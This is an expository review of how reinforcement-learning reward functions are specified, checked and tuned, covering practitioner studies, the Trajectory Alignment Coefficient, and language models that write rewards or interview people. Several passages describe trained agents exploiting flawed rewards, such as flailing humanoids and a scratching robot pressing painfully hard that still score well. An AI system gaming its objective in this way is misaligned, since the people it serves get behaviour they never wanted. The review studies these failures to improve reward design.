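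The test also shows a general limit of penalties, since enough successes will outweigh any finite penalty. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that designers should therefore not express absolute clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a system can violate an exclusion if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

Knox and colleagues struggled to write better terms themselves. One candidate measured progress as the share of the route covered. It gives the same score to a taxi service that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although the researchers would much rather use the second. They also had no obvious way to weigh progress against broken laws or frightened passengers, and suggested converting everything into money. Governments already do this for some outcomes. In 2020, the US Department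 of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to value small reductions in the risk of death. For other outcomes, designers would have to ask people what they would pay, and the gambling experiments suggest that the prices people give will sometimes conflict with their choices.

### Later reward functions for driving

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar problems in other driving research. A dozen of the works they list used a single hand-set penalty for any collision, so a light bump received the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine left out passenger comfort. They also repeat the warning that a car blocked by an obstacle may score higher by crashing into it than by waiting, because the penalties for waiting add up.

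The same test applies to a newer formula, from *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025). A simulated road user earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for each collision, and may keep driving after colliding. Ignoring discounting, a car that collided once on every trip but still reached its goal would score 0.25 per trip, ranking above a parked car, which would score 0. These cars exist only in simulation, but the formula would be a poor starting point for a real car.

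Researchers have also continued to use reward shaping. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) reward simulated cars for staying near the centre of the road and for moving along it at 2.5 metres per second or more. They set most of the weights at random, partly to fill the simulation with different kinds of driver, so these formulas aren't meant to represent one person's goal.

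### Thirty practitioners and four numbers

A reviewer can't tell from a published reward function what its writer wanted, and so has to assume a goal, such as avoiding crashes. Booth and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of the simulated creature by giving all 30 participants the same goal. The participants, from four American research universities, were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course on it.

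The task, called Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small grid:

- Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves.
- The creature is hungry unless it ate in the previous step.
- It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty.
- At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and only drinking at the water cures this.

The goal is for the creature to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They thought aloud as they worked, and the ten whose creatures stayed fed for the most steps earned a $10 bonus.

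This table shows the rewards that state the goal directly, alongside those of two participants:

| Condition | Direct statement | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each participant's rewards and counted the rewards as valid if this behaviour fed the creature as well as the direct statement did. Of the 30 participants, 25 (83%) had written rewards that were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) had written rewards that were valid when the two were as far apart as possible. The corners changed at random each time a participant trained a new creature, so some participants may never have seen the hardest layout.

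All of the available algorithms could learn from the direct statement, but 97% of participants still shaped their rewards, for example by adding points for quenching thirst. They had probably brought the habit from harder tasks, where shaping helps. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

### Why P25's creature keeps drinking

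Of the participants, 83% confused reward with value, scoring each condition by how good it seemed. P25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that "not thirsty" was better than "not hungry", and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. P25's rewards made it best to drink forever.

This is a reasonable judgement of the creature's prospects, since a creature that is hungry but not thirsty can go and eat, whereas one that is fed but thirsty must soon walk back to the water. But it also lets a creature that never eats collect a reward of 0.3 at every step.

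Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids used in the study. A creature that reaches the food without becoming thirsty earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way. It then earns about 10 by eating for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, and loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The round trip takes 28 steps and earns about 3.7. If the creature instead spends those 28 steps drinking at the water, it earns up to 8.4, or about 4.8 if it is thirsty for a tenth of the time. Eating is even less rewarding than this comparison suggests, because the creature has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food without becoming thirsty.

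Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the creature visits a condition. Knowing this didn't always prevent mistakes. P23 said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since the creature would collect points at the water instead of looking for food, but still gave that condition a reward of 0.5. P23's rewards worked in the easy layouts, but in the hardest one the creature would get the most reward by staying hungry.

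Booth and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the main cause of invalid rewards was neglecting how rewards accumulate. P25 and P23 show how the mistake happens, but the totals are weaker evidence of how often it made rewards invalid. If 25 people scored conditions by how good they were and 14 people wrote valid rewards, at least nine of those who scored this way still wrote valid rewards. Testing the explanation would require a second group taught to add up the rewards of a whole trajectory before choosing any numbers.

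### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error also causes what Booth and colleagues call overfitting. A reward function is overfitted if it works well with the designer's algorithm and settings but does worse than another reward function across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

They first looked for this without participants, by training creatures on 5,196 reward functions and ranking the functions by how often the creatures were fed. When they repeated the training with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. This is partly because the discount factor helps determine which behaviour is best, so changing it changes the goal. But changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the creature's estimates, gave a correlation of just 0.11.

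Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 reward functions that participants wrote, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One function kept the creature fed for about 46 of the 200 steps in each episode with one algorithm, and for almost none with another. Random variation in training also lowers such correlations, so Booth and colleagues repeated some of the most extreme comparisons many more times. The differences remained.

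They then retrained creatures on every reward function that each participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, another function the participant had tried kept the creature fed for at least four more steps per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. With one algorithm, P20 had tried rewards that kept the creature fed for about 28 steps per episode, but submitted rewards that kept it fed for about one step every five episodes.

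The test did not account for the algorithm and settings that participants had chosen, so it can't distinguish rewards tuned too closely to one algorithm from rewards that were a bad choice overall. The computer experiments are better evidence that overfitting happens, and the participants' results show that practitioners often abandon a function that would have worked better elsewhere.

A domain expert who watches a trained system sees the combined effect of the reward function and the learning algorithm. If a greenhouse controller behaves badly, the grower can't tell whether the reward function is wrong or the controller hasn't learned to follow it. Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners write two reward functions, one that states the goal and one that helps the system learn.

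Language models can now do much of the trial and error in writing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes several reward functions, trains a policy on each, examines the results and revises the best. These rewards typically far surpass human-written ones, but researchers judge them with a reference score that people wrote, which can also be wrong. On two tasks that required a humanoid robot to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In another task, a robot that scratched a simulated patient's itch scored well despite once pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters, both from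 the research team, but it takes little special training to tell whether a robot is walking or rocking in place.

### Lay people who wrote goals and rewards

Trained practitioners often write invalid rewards, so lay people might do much worse, and might be better off listing the facts they want to be true at the end. Rani and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an artificial intelligence course. In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they stated the behaviour once as a goal, by choosing facts such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and once as rewards, by filling in a grid of scores for facts and actions.

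The first results surprised the researchers, who ran two more versions to find an explanation:

| Version | People | Answers in each format | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos also showed when facts stopped being true | 5 | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts but not actions | 15 | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

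In the main study, people often included intermediate steps in the goal. They chose "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. About three-quarters of the incorrect goals contained facts that didn't belong, and hardly any were wrong only because they left facts out. The reward grid allowed intermediate steps, because a score for holding the suitcase doesn't require the robot to be holding it at the end.

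Once the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, goals did slightly better than rewards, but only by one answer out of 15, and all the answers came from five people. The results suggest that lay people can write rewards about as well as goals in tasks like these, and that a small change in what they see can matter more than which of the two they write.

In the main study, people still took 81% longer to write rewards than goals, and they rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals. Most found goals easier. Another 15 people only had to pick which of three videos matched a given specification, and they did so almost equally well for goals (93.3%) and rewards (91.1%).

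Participants more often specified too much than too little, the opposite of what Rani and colleagues had expected. In the main study, 13.3% of all goals and 35.6% of all rewards were correct but overspecified, while 8.9% of rewards and no goals were correct but underspecified. In the other two versions, every correct answer was overspecified. This doesn't conflict with Bond and colleagues' finding that students omitted more than half of their objectives, because those students started with a blank page, while these participants had six or seven facts in front of them.

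The results also do not show that lay people write better rewards than practitioners. The tasks Rani and colleagues used involved no chance, and the systems could not get stuck in loops. P25's mistake does harm only if the creature can stay at the water and collect the same points repeatedly. Rani and colleagues also required each answer to reproduce one behaviour in one setting, while participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study had to find rewards that worked in 12 layouts. Both groups added scores that the goal didn't need. In the simple tasks, these often did no harm and counted as overspecification, but on the Hungry-Thirsty grid they could keep the creature hungry.

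### What a study of domain experts would add

Hungry-Thirsty shows that people who know the theory can write a faulty reward function even when it has only four numbers and they know exactly what they want. It doesn't show how often this happens in other tasks, and its design ruled out two of the most common mistakes. Participants couldn't omit a consideration, because the form listed all four conditions, and they had no competing wishes of their own to weigh. A domain expert has to decide which considerations to include. For example, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that rewarding short hospital stays can encourage staff to send patients home too early.

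Some of the practitioners' errors may come from their training. A physician who has never trained an algorithm has no reason to add points to speed up its learning. But physicians might still reward good treatment as well as good results, because their guidelines describe both. The reward function in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* includes a bonus for choosing an intervention that matches the patient's main area of risk, whether or not the intervention prevents anything.

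Reward-value confusion probably affects domain experts too. Knox and Peter Stone reported in 2015 that non-experts who trained a system by giving it feedback were similarly short-sighted, so the mistake doesn't seem to depend on expertise. Physicians may be especially prone to it, since judging a patient's condition usually involves predicting how the patient will do.

Newer studies have not settled the matter, because few of them involve domain experts. Muslimani and colleagues gave the Hungry-Thirsty task to 11 practitioners and used the task's own score in place of an expert's preferences. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 practitioners tuned rewards for a simulated lunar lander, and one of the researchers played the expert. Ten of the 11 chose to give frequent rewards instead of rewarding only the outcome. In *MyoInteract* (2026), 12 participants, eight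 of them new to reinforcement learning, set up movement tasks for a simulated user. They generally found the interface intuitive, but ease of use, like the confidence of Siu's participants, is a poor guide to correctness.

Even in medicine, modellers often write the reward function on the experts' behalf. In *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*, they designed one to reflect a clinician's view of patients on the waiting list. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses three tasks that have real specialists: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and driving on a motorway. One language model plays the stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they draw up a short list of measurable considerations. The method then generates hypothetical outcomes, such as few critical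 cases under a long lockdown or more cases under lighter rules, and learns the weights from comparisons between these outcomes.

This produced better reward functions than asking a language model to write one directly. Even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often helped the model no more than no description. But a formula or another language model answered the comparisons, so we don't yet know whether an epidemiologist would find the invented outcomes believable enough to judge.

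*Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* proposes that clinicians and patients define the reward function together, but it is a plan for future systems. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* comes closer to the missing experiment. Thirteen psychiatrists and nine primary care doctors completed its study on choosing antidepressants. In one condition, they used sliders to set the importance of each criterion, and the program immediately reranked the drugs.

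These specialists state weights in their own field and can immediately see what the weights imply. But each ranking concerns a single choice of drug, so no reward accumulates over time, and the ranking would not reveal whether a doctor had confused reward with value. To find out whether doctors make this mistake, as P25 did, researchers would have to ask them to score a patient's condition week by week, then show them the course of treatment that earns the most points.

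## Checking a draft reward function against ranked behaviour, from 2021

A practitioner can check a reward function without training a system on it. A domain expert ranks a few trajectories from best to worst, and the practitioner calculates their returns and sees whether the reward function puts them in the same order. This is quicker than watching a trained system, and it avoids confusing faults in the reward function with faults in the learning algorithm.

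In 2021, Knox and colleagues checked reward functions against a single pair of behaviours, a parked car and a car that crashes halfway. Other researchers proposed more general tests around the same time. Muslimani and colleagues point out that some of these measure the distance between two reward functions, which helps only someone who already has the right one, while others only classify a reward function as aligned or not aligned, so a practitioner revising one can't tell whether the last change improved it.

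### Counting the pairs that agree

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a score between those extremes. It takes every pair that the expert has ranked and compares the expert's order with the order of the returns:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the formula rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the formula ties, and Y is the number that only the expert ties. The result, known as Kendall's tau-b, is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

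The driving example from earlier gives four outcomes to rank:

| Outcome | Expected return | Formula's rank | Expert's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Trip with a one-in-ten chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Car stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Certain crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The formula's ranking differs from the expert's only on whether the risky trip is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

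A tie lowers the coefficient less than a wrong order does. For example, a formula that gives 10 points for a safe trip and 0 for anything else still ranks the risky trip (now worth 9) above the parked car, and ties the parked car with the certain crash. With four agreements, one disagreement and one tie, the coefficient is 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55. If the formula had ranked the crash above the parked car, the coefficient would have been 0.33.

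The practitioner can repair the first formula by setting the penalty for a crash to 91 points. The risky trip then returns −0.1, all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1. But under the new formula, a car that crashes on one trip in eleven still ranks above a parked one, because its expected return is (10 × 10 − 91)/11, or about 0.8. Most experts would object to that, but the coefficient doesn't reflect it because it covers only the trajectories that the expert ranked.

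The check can show that a formula is missing a term, which questions about weights cannot. Suppose two nights in the greenhouse have the same temperatures and fuel use, but the grower, who can see the crop, prefers the night that left it dry. A formula without humidity gives both nights the same score whatever its weights, so the coefficient can't reach 1. If the coefficient stays below 1 through every revision, that suggests that a term is missing or that the grower's answers are inconsistent.

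### Why the trajectories should start in the same place

A good check should ignore harmless shaping, the kind that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step for some fixed score Φ. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each later score is added once and subtracted once, so only the score of the starting state remains. If all the trajectories start in the same state, their returns shift by the same amount, and neither their order nor the coefficient changes.

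Safe shaping can reverse the order of two returns when their starting states differ. Suppose the greenhouse controller runs indefinitely, with γ = 0.9 and the original reward −|T − 20| − F. A house that starts at 20 °C and stays there loses one point an hour, for a return of −10. A house that starts at 18 °C loses two points in the first hour and one in each later hour, for a return of −11. Adding a safe bonus, with Φ equal to 5 at 20 °C and 0 elsewhere, lowers the first return to −15 and leaves the second at −11, although the controller does the right thing in both houses.

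Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that never end, the trajectories in each pair must share a starting state, or a distribution of starting states, for the coefficient to stay the same under every bonus of this form. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the coefficient unchanged in these tasks, but such a constant can matter in tasks that stop early, like the cart's.

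### Choosing between ready-made formulas

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, all of whom had done research in reinforcement learning. The test used Hungry-Thirsty, the task with four rewards in which a creature must drink before it can eat. The practitioners watched 12 video clips that a "domain expert" had ranked, then chose the better of two ready-made reward functions. They made four such choices under each of three conditions.

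| Information shown | Share of better choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two formulas | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| Formulas and coefficients | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| Formulas, coefficients and a plot of the two rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, 55% of the participants chose no better than chance, even though the formulas in 11 of the 12 pairs differed widely in quality. In those pairs, the worse formula kept the creature fed for an average of only one or two of the 200 steps, and the better one for about 30 to 50. Three participants chose perfectly without help. Most of the 11 participants liked the version with the plot best because it showed which clips the formula had ranked wrongly.

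The researchers ranked the clips themselves, without a real domain expert, by the number of steps the creature was fed. They used the same measure to decide which choice was better, so a participant who picked the higher coefficient was following a strong hint about the answer. The study shows that the coefficient can convey the information in a correct ranking to a practitioner, but it does not show that a real expert would rank the clips correctly. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but this difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time an expert would need to rank the clips.

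All the ranked clips came from one layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, where most of the faulty formulas in the study by Booth and colleagues still led to good behaviour. Ranking clips from that layout can still reveal a fault, because the clips include clumsy behaviour. An example uses the formula of P25, the participant whose creature earned the most reward by drinking forever. In one imagined run, the creature eats for 5 steps, is hungry and thirsty for 20, and is hungry but not thirsty for the other 175. In another, the figures are 40, 60 and 100. The creature eats eight times as much in the second run, but P25's formula gives that run 10 points and the first run 37.5.

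Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, a manageable number for an expert to compare. To see whether 12 were enough, Muslimani and colleagues calculated the coefficients of 54 reward functions from small samples and from 1,200 trajectories. The correlation between the two sets of coefficients averaged 0.83 with 12 trajectories and 0.93 with 25. They had picked a mixture of poor, middling and good trajectories, and they warn that a sample from one part of the task can miss faults in other parts.

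### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

Choosing between two finished formulas is easier than writing one, so *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (January 2026) asked 11 practitioners to set a formula's weights from scratch. The formula was for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down between two flags. It has eight terms, including distance from the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing.

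This time, one of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips, without seeing any figures, and picked the better clip in each. For instance, the researcher preferred a quick crash to a crash after a long hover that used up fuel. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, both groups saw the return of each clip and could check, for each pair, whether the formula ranked the clips as the researcher had. Six of the 11 participants also saw the coefficient.

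The reward functions from those six led to landings on the pad in 63% of test runs on average, against 20% for the other five. The difference is only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). The individual results, in order of the final coefficient, show how uneven it was:

| Final coefficient | Saw the coefficient | Landings on the pad | Adjustments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | yes | 99% | 89 |
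| 0.76 | yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.68 | no | 0% | 8 |
| 0.64 | no | 99% | 86 |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.61 | no | 0% | 21 |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.41 | no | 0% | 54 |
| 0.24 | no | 0% | 79 |

Only one person in the group without the coefficient had any successful landings. The lowest scores all corresponded to failure and the two highest to success, but scores between 0.61 and 0.73 corresponded to anything from no landings to a perfect record. A practitioner who stops at 0.7 has therefore learned very little about how the lander will behave.

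Two of the failures, with final scores of 0.42 and 0.41, happened because the participants gave the distance term the wrong sign, so their formulas rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. One of these participants had the coefficient on screen. From a score of 0.42, a designer can tell that the formula often contradicts the expert, but not which term is responsible. The researchers propose a version that would examine each term separately.

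The participant who ended at 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This formula rewards a safe landing off the pad as much as one on it, which the coefficient can detect if the ranked clips include safe landings off the pad. An untrained lander will also rarely land safely by accident, so it will rarely receive any reward to learn from. The coefficient can't detect this problem because it measures whether a formula states the right goal, not whether an algorithm can learn from it.

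People with the coefficient rated their workload about 30% lower than people without it, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50.

### Letting a program do the tuning

A program could make those adjustments itself, but the coefficient gives it little guidance. A small change in a weight usually flips no pairs, so the score stays the same and doesn't show which direction is better. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* replaces it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

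Soft-TAC = average over all pairs of y × tanh(α(G(A) − G(B)))

Here y is 1 if the expert prefers trajectory A and −1 if the expert prefers B, and G is the return under the current weights. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows, each pair counts as almost exactly 1 or −1, and the average approaches the ordinary coefficient. The program changes the weights in small steps that raise the average.

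An answer that contradicts the current formula has very different effects under Soft-TAC and the usual Bradley–Terry method. Suppose the grower prefers the warm night, which returns −8, to the thrifty night, which returns −2 minus three times the penalty for a cold hour. The table shows how strongly this answer pushes the penalty upwards under each method, with α = 1.

| Current penalty | Warm return minus thrifty return | Push under Bradley–Terry | Push under Soft-TAC |
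|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | −3 | 2.86 | 0.03 |

Soft-TAC adjusts the formula twice as strongly as Bradley–Terry when the formula scores two behaviours about equally. If the formula strongly favours the wrong behaviour, Bradley–Terry's adjustment is almost a hundred times larger than Soft-TAC's, and the answer has almost no effect under Soft-TAC.

This is useful if the grower pressed the wrong button. The researchers add that it keeps the program from overfitting to answers that depend on something the formula leaves out. But an expert whose judgement is better than the draft will also give answers that strongly contradict it, and the analyst should ask about those. An analyst who uses Soft-TAC could list the pairs it fails to match and show them to the expert.

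The paper proves that random mistakes in the answers do not change which reward function is best if every answer is more likely to be right than wrong, some available function matches all the correct answers, and α approaches infinity. At that limit the curve becomes a step again and gives the program no slope to follow, so the experiments used α = 1, where the guarantee does not strictly hold. Systematic errors can violate the first condition, because an expert who misjudges a certain kind of pair will get it wrong more often than right.

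In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad in 70% of runs, those trained with the Bradley–Terry method in 50%, and those trained on the game's own reward function in 100%. The difference between the first two could be chance. Soft-TAC did about as well as the participants who had seen the coefficient, but it learned from all 148 pairs, while they had watched only 15. On two other simulated tasks, a neural network learned from the ratings of six or seven people. Soft-TAC did as well as the usual method or slightly better, and both fell far short of training on the true reward.

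The clearest gains came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. When the preferences simply favoured faster laps, the average lap took 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with the Bradley–Terry method, where preference pairs that the method could not match had lowered the weight on progress. The researchers also learned an aggressive and a timid driving style from 118 pairs. The aggressive car hit its opponents and left the track more often than a car trained on the default reward, but did not finish significantly higher.

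### Language models as reward writers

These methods tune weights on terms that a person has chosen. In 2023, language models began to write the terms as well. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each and kept the function whose policy scored best on the task's own metric. The system then gave GPT-4 a summary of how each term had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 revisions for the next round. After five rounds, the resulting reward functions outperformed those written by the tasks' designers on 83% of 29 tasks.

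Eureka relied heavily on success metrics that people had already defined for each task, such as whether a pair of robot hands had turned a cup halfway round. It showed that a language model can turn a known goal into a reward function, which practitioners do badly, but people still had to choose the goal.

One of its experiments shows that a metric can leave out qualities people care about. A person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and typed comments on its gait, which GPT-4 used to revise the reward. Twenty people new to the project then watched videos of this runner and of one trained for the metric alone. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, although it was slower. The researchers describe its gait as safer and more stable.

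In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) searched for a reward function without using a metric to score the trained drivers. They stated the goal in a sentence about winning races with good sportsmanship. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to pick five for training. A second model compared the trained drivers in pairs, and one of the researchers commented on the winner of those comparisons.

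When a person wrote the comments, all ten repetitions of the experiment had produced a driver that stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track after four rounds. When a language model wrote them, only three of ten did. The person's comments mattered, though they came from a researcher who knew the system well.

The coefficient probably contributed little. In a separate test, it took about 100 comparisons before it could predict clearly better than chance which driver the second model would prefer, and the search had collected at most 40. This use is much harder than the one in Hungry-Thirsty, where 12 complete runs could separate a formula that feeds the creature from one that doesn't. Here, every candidate came from a competent model and the differences were smaller.

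A check against ranked behaviour can also be too easy to pass. During the work for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), the researchers tested whether each new formula gave more reward to an expert robot than to one acting at random. The test rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, so they dropped it. An expert's time is better spent ranking behaviours that a plausible but faulty formula might put in the wrong order.

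The main purpose of that work was to find out which parts of these systems help. Its benchmark, BIRD, runs 14 published methods on shared code, so that researchers can switch one design choice on or off while the rest stays the same. They tested 30 choices on nine robot tasks, and only four clearly raised the score:

- letting the model see its last four exchanges
- summarising the feedback it receives
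- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward function
- judging candidates by whether they succeed at the task

The first three improve the search, and only the last states the goal more directly. Many of the other choices had effects too uncertain to judge, so some of them may help a little. The researchers then combined a handful of simple choices into two new methods, which scored higher than all the published methods they tested, though a higher score means better behaviour only if the score measures what people want.

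### What a video leaves out

To find out, two of the researchers watched 257 clips and rated how fully the robot had completed its task. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Average rating by people | Average benchmark score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
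| Moving simple simulated bodies | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Physical care of a patient | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The last two correlations are both low, but probably for opposite reasons. In the humanoid tasks, people could see flaws that the benchmark didn't measure. The formula rewards posture and forward speed, and the nine high-scoring policies that the raters judged unnatural achieved both by flailing.

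In Assistax, the set of care tasks, the benchmark measured things that raters could not see. Raters gave the robot arm credit for reaching the patient and holding a plausible pose, but at that camera distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the patient, let alone how hard. Neither the video nor the reference reward was enough to catch the robot that pressed painfully hard while scratching an itch. That robot did poorly on Assistax's separate score for patients' preferences.

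The raters also agreed with each other less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Their confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. High-confidence ratings were closest to the benchmark, but low-confidence ratings were no further from it than medium-confidence ones.

Language models that judge from video have the same difficulty and some others. The model judge in the BIRD searches saw 20 frames from each run, so it would miss a brief blow between two frames. On poor policies, it differed from the benchmark about as much as people did, but on the best ones it differed by nearly twice as much (0.42 against about 0.23), and that is where telling good from very good matters most in a search. It also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, which people noticed only when they looked at the clips.

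In Gran Turismo, an older model agreed with people 63% of the time from video alone and 74% when it also had data from the car, so measurements help. People agreed with one another 79% of the time from video alone, so those who know a task evidently get more out of the same video.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving model judges the quantities on which success depends, such as speed, and human experts should see them too. Showing experts the draft formula's score encourages them to repeat its mistakes, but showing them the measured force in newtons beside the video does not. Someone still has to choose which readings to show. A nurse would probably ask about force immediately, while a roboticist who sees the arm reach its target may not think of it.

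## Language models that question people about what they want, from 2023

Since 2023, researchers have had language models interview people about their goals, a job that analysts used to do. A nurse and a roboticist notice different things because they know different kinds of work. Language models have learned from text about both, so they can raise points that either person might miss.

Such a system keeps a record of what the person has said, uses it to choose the next question, and adds the answer. When the questions stop, it turns the record into a requirements document, a program or a judge of new behaviour. Regan and Boutilier's method worked the same way, but its record was a set of intervals and each question concerned one reward. A language model's record is usually just the transcript, so people can bring up anything, but nobody can prove that the model has asked enough questions.

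### Five minutes of questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with 388 people, most recruited online. Participants had about five minutes to convey which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

OpenAI's GPT-4 conducted the interviews. Before each question, it received the topic, the conversation so far and an instruction to ask something informative but easy to answer. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for people to judge, such as the email address user.name+alias@example.co.uk. Another group wrote a paragraph about what they wanted instead. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript or paragraph to estimate how likely the person was to say yes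 to each.

Asking questions did better than the written paragraph in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on whether the measure took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, although the difference was not significant on the topic of stealing bread. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph.

The email task is the closest to a written requirement. GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs people wrote than with no information, though the difference may be chance. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted user@domain.edu. Asking about invented examples was the only kind of questioning that significantly improved predictions over having no information. An example shows a person one consequence of their rule, and they can reject that consequence without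 having to think of the exception first.

### What counts as respectful

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a dialogue to build a separate reward function for each person. In their main study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo, more than half of them unfamiliar with reinforcement learning, watched a simulated agent move around its own orchard and three belonging to its neighbours. Participants taught the system what they considered respectful behaviour by the agent.

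The system grouped a large pool of trajectories by similarity, showed a typical one from each group, and asked the person to explain in a few sentences whether the agent was respectful. It then showed the person a language model's guess about what they were paying attention to, along with alternatives to consider. For example, the guess might be that the person cared about the agent staying in its own orchard, and the alternatives might be litter or stolen apples. After responding, the person could explain the trajectories again, and seven of the 21 people did.

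The system next asked about the trajectory with the highest uncertainty, where

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the uncertainty is 0.02. If it gives each 0.5, the uncertainty is 1.

The language model itself serves as the finished reward function, labeling new trajectories based on the conversation. Because it is given whole trajectories, its labels can depend on the order of events. Some participants cared whether the agent picked up litter before apples, or whether it entered an orchard while the owner was away. In total, the participants used 12 considerations, and only two participants relied on the same set.

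In a second study, nine people chose what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's judgements of new cases. The figures for respect are adjusted so that guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
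| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |

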